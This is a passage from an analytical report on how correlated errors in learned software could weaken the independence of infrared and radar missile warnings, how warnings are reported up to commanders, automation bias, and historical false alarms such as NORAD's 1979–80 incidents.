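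Russia, whose Soviet-era satellites produced a false alarm in 1983, does not always require both sensors either. According to research cited by Barrett and colleagues, the Russian system can send a "missile attack" signal from radar data alone, though the radars may then have to track the target for longer and meet stricter criteria.

### The effect of one shared fault

Suppose the infrared channel, meaning the sensor and all its processing, wrongly reports a missile in 1 of every 1,000 false events. The radar channel does the same. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million events. Now suppose a common-cause error, a single fault that makes both channels wrong, also occurs in 1 of every 10,000 events:

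0.0001 + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000101, or about 1 in 9,900

Joint errors are now about a hundred times as frequent, although the shared fault is ten times rarer than the errors in either channel. Better sensors that made each channel's own errors ten times rarer would still leave the joint rate at about 1 in 10,000, because the shared fault would cause nearly all joint errors.

The previous section used prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that a launch is real. If both channels always detect real launches, two independent reports would raise the probability to 91%. With the shared fault, the same two reports would raise it to only 9%.

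Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving?*, give a more general formula for two channels with the same small error rate *p*:

joint error rate ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the channels' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. The shared fault in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make joint errors 11 times as frequent as if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, both channels would be wrong about once in 1,700 events, so adding the second channel would prevent only 40% of the first one's errors.

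Measuring such a small correlation is difficult. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving two channels are independent enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. For a joint error rate of one in a million, that means roughly three million events. The Space Force reported 6,500 potential events a month for its satellites, and at that rate collecting enough data would take almost 40 years. Engineers therefore have to look for what the channels share instead of waiting for joint failures to reveal it.

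### How learned software could link the channels

Infrared and radar warnings would be less independent if both relied on the same model or training data. One neural detector is unlikely to serve both channels, because infrared frames and radar echoes are very different inputs. But the Space Force's false-track filter uses motion, speed and altitude, which a radar can also measure. According to a U.S. Space Force directive from December 2022, a single unit, Delta 4, operates both space-based and ground-based warning sensors. It would make sense for the unit to adapt a successful filter to radar tracks, or to train two filters on the same simulated missiles. If the simulation got a foreign missile's speed wrong, both filters might then reject the real missile. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence of a shared filter.

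One sensor can cue another, directing it where to look. The same directive has Delta 4 provide "tipping and cueing" to missile defence forces, and Warrior Maven's *Pentagon Seeks New AI Enabled Tech to Destroy Enemy ICBMs* quotes an unnamed official describing how radar is turned on after a satellite detects a possible launch. The warning radars depend less on cues, since the Department of Defense Inspector General says each one continuously monitors its own sector. But Hayes notes that by 2011 three of them also supplied tracks for missile defence, so it is plausible that they receive cues. It is unknown whether learned software produces any of those cues.

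A cue that only narrows the search mostly helps, because a radar searching a smaller area has fewer chances to detect something by accident. A cue that also makes the radar more sensitive is dangerous. Suppose a radar checks 10,000 positions around the predicted track and its noise follows a normal curve. Noise would produce at least one false detection in 0.3% of such searches with a threshold of five standard deviations, and in 27% with a threshold of four. A tracker that required several detections in a row would remove most of these, but the radar would still be most likely to confirm a false alarm where the satellite had raised one. A conventional cue would have the same effect, but a learned detector could make it more frequent by sending cues for new kinds of clutter.

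A learned correlator may wrongly match weak tracks from two sensors, even if each sensor correctly reported its track as probably not a missile. Suppose five weak radar tracks lie near a false infrared track, and the correlator has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The warning would cite two sensors, but the claim that both had seen the same missile would come only from the correlator. This is plausible because researchers have built learned correlators, and FORGE can match satellite hits with radar data. It is not publicly known whether FORGE uses a learned model to do so.

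**Labels from the other sensor.** Like the false-track filter, a radar classifier trained on real tracks would need labels, and satellite records would be an obvious source. If the satellites had missed a type of missile with a dim exhaust, the developers might label its radar tracks as false, and the classifier would learn to reject them. The radar would then miss the same missiles as the satellites. This is speculative for missile warning, because no public source explains how developers label radar tracks.

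### How often separately trained models fail together

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared detectors on images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. The table shows how often both detectors in a pair were wrong about the same object. The figure for independent errors is derived from the paper's results.

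| Pair | Shared errors, as a share of all objects |
|---|---|
| Same detector (YOLOv8n), two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| Two similar detectors (YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n), one camera | 14.5% |
| Two different detectors (YOLOv8n and FCOS), one camera | 7.8% |
| Two different detectors (FCOS and SSD), one camera | 7.1% |
| Expected if errors were independent | No more than about 4% |

YOLOv8n alone was wrong about 19.4% of objects, and adding a similar detector or a second camera corrected only a minority of its errors. Combining detectors with different designs helped much more, but even these shared about twice as many errors as they would have if their errors were independent.

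In their older experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday images. When both networks learned from the same data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data reduced this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while a different network design made almost no difference. The two designs had the same basic structure, with an extra layer in one, and this similarity may explain the disagreement with Nagao and Machida about design.

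The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other nearly always made a mistake too. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to avoid shared errors, which brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

Similar results have appeared for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, roughly twice the baseline or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions,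 compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If warning software behaved like this, replacing two crews' judgments with two models' could make joint errors more common, even if each model made fewer mistakes than the crew it replaced.

### Do these results apply to infrared and radar?

These findings apply only partly to an infrared satellite and a radar. The language models were given the same questions, and the image detectors were given much the same scene in visible light. The satellite and radar do not share an input in this way, so a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 would be a poor estimate for them.

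In the closest experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues used what they call toy sensors, giving each network a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This reduced the correlation more efficiently than their other methods did, but the networks were still far from independent. The researchers caution that the result does not transfer directly to cameras, laser scanners and radars, which differ from one another much more than two views of a digit do.

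Work on driverless cars suggests that combining sensors that work on different physical principles protects against errors that begin in a sensor, but much less against errors that begin in the software afterwards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distance. It also describes how software can freeze or delay data before fusion, and how a calibration fault can shift measurements while every sensor appears healthy. The paper classifies faults and does not provide a failure rate for missile warning.

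How well a second sensor protects against error also depends on what is being confirmed. Infrared and radar data give good independent evidence that a rocket exists, but much weaker evidence of whether it carries a warhead or a scientific payload, since both sensors would correctly detect either one. If two learned classifiers had trained on the same library of simulated missiles, both could mistake an unfamiliar research rocket for a weapon, and their agreement would falsely appear to confirm an attack.

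### The case for learned software

Two channels that are only partly independent are still better than one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how much of the benefit expected from independent programs a group of programs actually delivers. In the earlier example, that share is 90%. Two channels with the shared fault are wrong together a hundred times as often as independent ones, but still only about a tenth as often as one channel alone. Both figures are true, so supporters of installing the software could quote the 90% and opponents the hundredfold increase.

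Learned software could also make joint errors rarer. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster, though this is a prediction and not a test result. If a learned filter removed 80% of the infrared channel's false reports and left the radar channel alone, the joint error rate in the independent case would fall from one in a million to one in five million. Even if the filter also introduced a shared fault, joint errors would still be rarer than before as long as that fault occurred less than once in 1.25 million events. That limit is demanding, but it assumes that the old system had no shared faults.

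The old system probably has some shared faults too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which separately written conventional programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training can misread a requirement in the same way, and an ambiguous specification can mislead all of them. The paper also cites evidence that several versions can be more reliable than one even when they aren't independent. If warning software already had a shared fault in 1 of every 10,000 events, a learned component that caught half of those cases would nearly halve the joint errors.

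Learned software should therefore have to meet the same standard as the software it replaces. This is harder to check because engineers can compare the rules of conventional programs, whereas two trained models can share a weakness that doesn't appear in the code of either.

Some driverless-car engineers try to protect independence by keeping sensing channels separate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues against combining cameras, radar and laser scanners in a single channel, because the car may then need every sensor to be working. It favors separate subsystems that could each operate the car safely, and calculates the chance of a joint failure as *p*². Separation would help in missile warning too, by at least giving an officer two results to compare. But the *p*² figure assumes that the subsystems fail independently,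 and separate wiring would not prevent two models from learning the same mistake.

### Two confirmations or one repeated judgment

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that AI agents voting on a decision can fail together, even if they are different models, when they rely on the same faulty evidence. It proposes grouping their judgments by the evidence they share. Missile warning needs a similar grouping. For some faults, a satellite report and a radar report should count as one source if they used the same filter or if one sensor supplied the other's training labels.

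Two warnings can name the same satellite and the same radar but be produced differently. In the first, the radar tracked the object at its normal threshold before any cue arrived, and the crew checked the match. In the second, the radar found the object only after a satellite cue had lowered its threshold, and a learned correlator made the match. A log that listed only the sensors would be identical for both. To tell them apart, an officer would need to know when the cue arrived, what threshold the radar used and which program matched the tracks.

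A call to the radar site might establish whether its crew saw the object before receiving the cue. But somebody would have to record in advance whose data supplied the training labels for the radar's classifier.

Even from a complete record, the officer could not tell how strongly the errors were correlated. The officer would learn only that the two reports might be weaker evidence than two independent ones. In the earlier example, the probability that the launch was real would be 1% if the second report merely repeated the first and 91% if the reports were fully independent.

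## What reaches the commander

Between an infrared detection and a presidential briefing, people and machines repeatedly shorten the description of what the sensors found. Software reduces sensor data to an event report. An operator releases the report as a data message and describes it aloud, and officers in a conference turn several such reports into an assessment. SI 534-16 and its 2004 predecessor describe the early steps in detail, but the spoken formats they show are for theater warning, which is formally separate from ITW/AA, so the strategic formats may differ.

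### From the screen to the spoken report

An operator must check that an event report is valid before releasing it. USSTRATCOM's 2004 directive drew its definitions of valid events from past launches and called them general guidelines, so the operator had some room for judgment. Releasing the report sends a data message to theater users. SI 534-16 requires these messages to include an estimated time of impact and an estimated impact point or area at risk, with updates as better data arrive.

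The operator also opens a voice call, the First Detect First Report conference. The table compares the 2004 script described earlier with the 2011 version as Hayes quotes it.

| Line in the script | 2004 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Call sign of the reporting unit | Yes | Yes |
| Single or multiple launches | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest country to the launch | Yes | Yes |
| Direction of flight | Yes | No |
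| Areas at risk | Yes | If the theater's plans require it |
| Earliest time of impact | Yes | No |
| Confidence | No | No |
| How software processed the data | No | No |

An operator who knew that a learned classifier had identified the missile's type would have no set place to report it. Other channels may well carry this information. Censors removed most of the 2004 directive's section on data messages, but the directive's contents page lists a table headed "Source Identification" for one of the two broadcast services. That table might identify only stations, or it might include more detail. Newer formats could also have a field for processing method.

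Both scripts include one label about where the data came from. During a drill, the operator must start by saying "exercise" three times, presumably so that nobody mistakes simulated missiles for real ones. This takes about two seconds, so the need for brevity alone does not rule out a spoken label for learned software.

In 2011 the other stations that confirmed or corrected the first report included mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan. These stations received data directly from up to three of the older warning satellites and processed it themselves. If one of them agreed with Buckley, its agreement was useful evidence against a software fault at Buckley, but weaker evidence against a sensor fault, because both might be using the same satellite. If both stations installed the same learned detector, their agreement would also be weak evidence against a software fault.

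The Missile Warning Center then reads out a summary. Under the 2004 directive, the center could discount information it considered invalid and add a clarification. Users can drop out once they have what they need, so some may have left before the summary. Under SI 534-16, the center should expect no response from some users, particularly during real events. A caveat given only in the summary would not reach a user who had already left to sound an alarm.

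Investigators could recover some of the missing detail later. The 2004 directive required stations to list their current software version in a daily situation report, so investigators could use a warning's date to find the version in use. Users could also request a search for an event within a 30-minute window, on a routine or emergency basis. The reply listed the satellites that had detected the event, the maximum intensity each had recorded, and whether it had detected motion. It had a space for comments but no separate line for the software that made the detection.

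### The warning conferences

Under the 2004 directive, the stations that reported a theater launch did not take part in the senior discussion about it. While the first call was still going on, the command center at Cheyenne Mountain asked the Pentagon to open a Missile Event Conference, where senior authorities learned of the event and received the regional assessments. Leaving the stations out probably kept the discussion short. But a senior officer who wanted to know how software had reached its result would have had to ask someone who had not been at the console.

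For attacks on North America, more senior people joined at each of the three conferences described earlier. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that duty officers handled the missile display conference, and the threat assessment conference brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 1979 there were 1,544 display conferences on routine matters, such as changes to sensors, and 78 on possible threats to the continent, a total of more than four a day. SI 534-16 later used the names "National Event" and "National Threat" for conferences, so the procedure may have changed.

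In 1980, duty officers could check some of NORAD's processing without understanding its software. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts, including NORAD. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so officers there could compare two separate computations. For the remaining radars, they received only NORAD's results.

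Direct feeds may still exist in some form, since Blair's timeline has satellite data going to several command posts at once. They would be a weaker check if every post received data that Buckley had already fused, because an error by Buckley's software would then appear at all of them.

Officers reduce the assessment further when they brief the president. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) expected leaders to receive the assessment by voice or video if time was very short. They contrasted this with the computer models that help a president during a hurricane. The Air Force was then leading work on a visual decision aid, which they wanted to be detailed enough to show a complicated situation accurately. A screen could display the sources of a warning without taking up speaking time, but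 its designers would still have to choose what to leave out, and a tidy map could hide doubtful data as easily as a short spoken summary could.

Conference managers have also changed their scripts. According to Chambers and colleagues, the conversation is now less like an interrogation, and its language is closer to what presidents are used to. This probably makes it easier for a president to ask a question, but it may also lead two briefers to describe the same evidence differently.

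A formal assessment can be very short. SI 534-16 requires commands to assess every nuclear detonation, even if they have already assessed earlier events "as YES". A one-word answer records the commander's conclusion but not how close the decision was.

### What "medium confidence" could mean

The warning teams' first report, about four minutes after launch, gives one of three levels of confidence: no, medium or high. Blair does not define the levels, and there appears to be no official public definition.

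Confidence words such as "medium" and "high" could stand for ranges of probability, with "medium" covering, say, 20% to 80%. They could also describe which checks a warning has passed, as they did under the old rule that any two of infrared, radar and strategic intelligence were enough for high confidence. Under such a rule, two weak sources could produce "high" confidence while one very strong source produced only "medium", and neither word would correspond to a fixed probability.

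An officer may also choose a word for its consequences, because "medium" is enough to get the president notified. Suppose that failing to report a real attack is 99 times as bad as disturbing the president for nothing. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the officer should make the call when:

99 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above 1%. An officer who reasoned this way could sensibly report medium confidence in a warning that was probably false. A president who took "medium" to mean roughly even odds would overestimate the danger.

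If fusion software produces a number, someone has to turn it into one of these words. Chambers and colleagues write that human analysts consider the international situation when they judge whether warning data are accurate. Agahi notes that AI systems may lack the political and military context needed to tell a launch from a threat, and analysts can supply it. An analyst may also know that a classifier has been mistaking sunlit clouds for missiles all week, and report low confidence despite a high score.

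But the analyst can also count the same context twice. In the earlier example of merging evidence, prior odds ten times higher raised the probability of a real launch from 23% to 75%. If someone had already raised the odds because of a crisis, an analyst who didn't know this and multiplied the odds by ten again for the same crisis would raise the 75% to 97%. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would need to know what the software had assumed about the crisis, which a label identifying the software as learned would not include.

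### What each person could find out in time

The table combines Blair's timeline with the released procedures. The questions are examples of what each person might reasonably get answered.

| Person | Time available | Likely to know | Could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite operator | Up to about three minutes | The track, its type and any warnings on the screen | Whether a second satellite also detected it |
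| Director of the Missile Warning Center | About three minutes for a first judgment, and several more before radar confirmation | Which stations agree and which sensors are out of service | Whether the radar found the object without a cue |
| President | Up to about seven minutes, including the choice of a response | A confidence level, the likely targets and the response options | Whether radar has confirmed the attack |

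Operators are closest to the data, but they may not be able to see all of it. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning. The sergeant used to check warnings against the sensor's settings and raw output, but new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. No public evidence shows that real crews have lost this access, but the story illustrates a limit of labels that disclose the use of machine learning. The sergeant already knows that a new algorithm is involved but has nothing to check it against.

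Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, likewise worries that operators will lack the time or information to challenge a neural network, and adds that a network's decision cannot necessarily be replicated. This is usually a smaller problem for a detector or classifier, because a network with fixed fitted values will normally give the same output for the same data. If the station had kept the data and the exact version of the network, engineers could run the case again, though probably after the crisis was over.

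The director has the best chance of connecting a warning to a known fault. In 2004 the Missile Warning Center approved planned maintenance at the theater stations and was told of any outage expected to last more than two minutes. If stations reported software changes in the same way, the director might know that one of them had installed a new classifier that morning. If the data links or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain fail, sensor units pass event data to the center by voice, in set formats, under SI 534-16. The center would then receive a software label only if those formats included a field for it.

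The president has the least opportunity to investigate. The one-minute briefing in Blair's timeline must also cover the consequences of each response option and a recommendation. Other advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views, and some may not join in time. The conversation could begin with a call to the president's mobile phone instead of the formal conference. Chambers and colleagues add that most people likely to take part have had very little exposure to the process.

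A missile fired from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a false report of such a launch off Oregon in October 1979. The report left William Odom, a White House military assistant, wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In that time a president could ask whether a second kind of sensor had detected the missile. An explanation of how a classifier works would help little unless an adviser could immediately say what it meant for the warning.

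### How people respond to advice from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Falcone and colleagues argue that it grows as operators move further from the original data, and that the rarity of attacks makes it worse. If no attack comes for ten years, a program that reports "no attack" every day will be correct roughly 3,650 times. That record may impress its users, but a program that could not detect an attack would have the same one.

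Falcone and colleagues' argument, which they did not test experimentally, applies better to detecting launches than to assessing a large attack on North America. Warning crews handle roughly ten real missile events a day, so they have plenty of chances to see the software detect or miss a launch, but they have no such experience of how it would judge a large attack.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and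 no lives depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a warning center.

Telling people that a judgment came from AI may not change how they use it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 people AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that the writer was an AI expert, told others it was a human expert, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views or how accurate they thought the message was.

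Readers can judge the reasoning in a policy argument for themselves, whereas an officer who cannot see the evidence behind a missile track might pay more attention to an AI label. The experiment still undermines the assumption that knowing AI was involved is enough to make people more careful.

Explanations and confidence scores have also had mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI, but that this alone did not improve their decisions. A person and a program may find the same cases difficult, and in those cases knowing that the program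 is unsure does not help the person find the right answer.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the second result. The average covers many kinds of task, and combinations tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI. An experienced crew looking at an unfamiliar launch could be such a case.

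In the most relevant test, described earlier, six Space Force satellite operators used the dashboard that Ray and colleagues call Collaborative Analyst-Machine Perception. The operators and software together were more accurate than the software alone. This supports keeping people involved, because it suggests that the operators corrected more errors than they introduced.

Six participants are too few to say much about other operators. Even if all six had improved on the software, up to 39% of all operators might fail to do so, at the 95% confidence level, because 0.61⁶ is about 5%. Simulated data also cannot show how a crew would treat a real missile that the simulation's designers had not imagined, or whether fear would make the crew more willing to accept the software's answer. The test also does not show whether operators benefited from knowing which judgments the software had made.

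### Would commanders benefit from knowing?

The argument for telling commanders about a learned component is strongest when that component is known to be faulty. As the earlier fusion examples showed, a faulty classifier can invalidate one warning and leave another unaffected, so a commander would need to know how far the current warning depended on it. A commander would also need to know this when the weapon is unfamiliar. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. A commander who knew that only the type label came from that model could doubt the label and still believe that a launch had occurred.

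In both cases the commander also has information about how reliable the component is, which the label "learned" alone does not provide. Suppose a learned detector is exactly as accurate as the conventional program it replaced, and a warning has a 50% chance of being real. A commander who halved the odds because of the label would lower this to 33% for no good reason, which could delay the response to a real attack.

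A label can also become useless through repetition. If SciTec's phrase "AI/ML throughout the stack" accurately describes FORGE, nearly every FORGE warning might carry the label, and it would not help anyone tell a doubtful warning from a sound one. The spoken word "exercise" works because it is rare among real warnings and listeners know how to respond. For learned software, it would be more useful to report that the warning rests on one classifier, or that the missile resembles nothing in the training data, if the system could establish this.

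A missile warning leaves no time to discuss its sources, and a president who spends a minute on the software has a minute less to consider whether to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of telling commanders about the software could reply that leaders already receive information about sources in other fields. Chambers and colleagues want intelligence about an enemy's preparations to be vetted and sourced, with its confidence and reliability made clear, but that intelligence might arrive hours or days before an attack, when there is still time to discuss it.

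The benefit therefore depends on who receives the information. An operator can look for a second detection, and the director of the Missile Warning Center can call a radar site or ask for a judgment that excludes a suspect classifier, so both have good reason to want the details. The president mainly needs to hear how much weaker the warning would be if the software were wrong. This arrangement requires trust in the staff, who may have automation bias themselves, so there is a case for also showing the details to presidential advisers trained to interpret them.

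It is unclear how much training would be enough. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a short briefing might make a sceptical officer too trusting. But they measured what participants already knew and did not train them, and people who had learned a little about AI may have been more enthusiastic about it from the start. An experiment that trained some warning crews and not others, then gave both groups correct and incorrect warnings with and without labels, would answer the question more directly.

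## What past errors show about tracing a judgment to its source

No public record describes a learned component misleading a missile-warning crew. The best evidence about how people trace a false judgment under pressure comes from older systems with hand-written software. Each case below covers what the display showed, what had produced it, how people found the cause, and how long they took.

### Test data on a live display, November 1979

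On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the account Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A heading on a National Security Archive page instead gives 1,400 missiles, and a former White House official recalled in his memoirs that Odom reported first 250 and then 2,200.

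The missiles came from a test scenario. Staff were using simulation software to test NORAD's new computer system, 427M, and the software's output somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake, and many retellings repeat this, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after a four-month inquiry that testing could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The investigators knew which data had caused the alarm but never established how the data had reached the screen.

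Officers recognized that the attack was false without that explanation. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD, and within 60 seconds they noticed that the two sets of data did not match. NORAD staff saw inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that contact with the radar sites showed no attack.

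Brown wrote that officials conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, so the two figures may have different start or end points.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) also reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown's account deserves more weight on this point. Although he had an interest in making the alarm look minor, he was writing in secret, soon after the event, and he admitted other mistakes.

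### False data from the sensor side

Brown also assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data had entered the system as real two more times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents.

On 5 March 1980, a new radar in California was being tested before entering service. Its computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. Two official memos differ on who was at fault. According to the Joint Chiefs' draft, the operator set the switch wrongly, but a Pentagon under secretary wrote that Buckley had given the wrong order.

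The sensor data had contradicted the display in November, but in March the false data came from the sensor side, so checking the sensor's output would have appeared to confirm them. Staff caught both errors immediately because they knew that tests were under way. A general was supervising each test, and for the second, the organisers had notified everyone 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open.

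A sensor can also detect a real object and misjudge it. The false report of a launch off Oregon in October 1979 began when a radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar generated a false launch and impact report. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the calculated range of impact points for one of them appeared to include the United States. In both cases, site staff would have truthfully answered yes if operators had called to ask whether the sensor had detected a real object.

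### The failed chip, June 1980

In *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, compared the declassified accounts of the next alarms. The table follows his reconstruction of 3 June 1980.

| Minutes after first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
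| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
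| 29 | NORAD formally reports "no" |
| 32 to 33 | The conference and SAC's alert end |

NORAD's equipment constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack message, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the communications equipment, which came after all analysis of the sensor data, so the message could be false even when the analysis was correct.

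NORAD's own screen received its information by a different route, and *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980) reports that no false data ever appeared there. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD also could not see what it was transmitting. The officers SAC would naturally ask about the warning could say what the sensors had detected, but they could not see the display that had caused the alarm.

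Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. Their reasons were that the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as an attack would, and the screens at different posts disagreed. The last two clues were available partly by luck, because they depended on the chip producing nonsense. The test scenario of November 1979 simulated a plausible attack, so officers had to rely mainly on the sensors.

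The reason the alarm lasted another half hour is less clear. Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes earlier. The higher conference also set off new precautions, including the takeoff in the Pacific. Podvig thinks that officers followed their checklists even though they had direct sensor data showing no attack, and that no checklist covered a display they did not trust.

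The chip does not explain all the false missile counts. Random 2s in a four-digit field can produce 15 numbers other than zero. These include 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020, which all appeared during the alarms, but not the 9,000 that appeared for a few seconds at the Pentagon's alternate command post on 28 May or the 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Podvig notices the same discrepancy. Either the chip could fail in other ways or something else was also wrong.

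The 6 June alarm came while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. Programmers had installed a software trap to catch the error, but it did not work. SAC again sent crews to start their engines, and it kept its alert going for 17 minutes, although NORAD formally denied an attack after about three and a half. In July, Brown told Carter that the suspected circuit would not fail again under test. The investigators' conclusion about the chip is probably right, but reaching it took NORAD, its suppliers and outside laboratories weeks of work.

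### What changed afterwards

NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November 1979 alarm, but officials had refused for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that after the alarm the Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain. This dealt with the cause of the alarm by keeping simulated attacks off the live computers.

The fixes for the June alarms made it easier to trace a message. New programs followed each outgoing message through each stage of preparation and checked that the result matched the input. A new display at NORAD showed what the other posts were receiving. Line checks no longer used the format of an attack message, and any message that reported missiles set off an alert at NORAD. The command posts also kept special voice circuits open so they could quickly compare what they saw.

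SAC also changed its procedure, which had required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive, SAC would in future wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for data directly from the satellites or radars. The change reduced the danger from another bad message but made SAC's precautions depend more heavily on the software that processed the sensor data.

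NORAD had previously kept no records of false messages that its own equipment produced. Its spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year, but nobody could check the figure or look for a pattern. In 1985, GAO told Congress that false events had continued after the fixes and that computers at NORAD and other commands still did not process data identically. Such differences make it harder to interpret a disagreement between two screens, because it might reflect a fault or just a normal difference between their programs.

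Brown also worried about the opposite mistake, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the June alarms well could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Learning to dismiss strange displays makes an officer less likely to be fooled by a failed chip, but easier to deceive for an enemy who can imitate that failure.

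### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported an American missile launch to a warning bunker outside Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. It then reported four more launches. In interviews decades later, Petrov recalled that the system had rated the report at its highest level of reliability.

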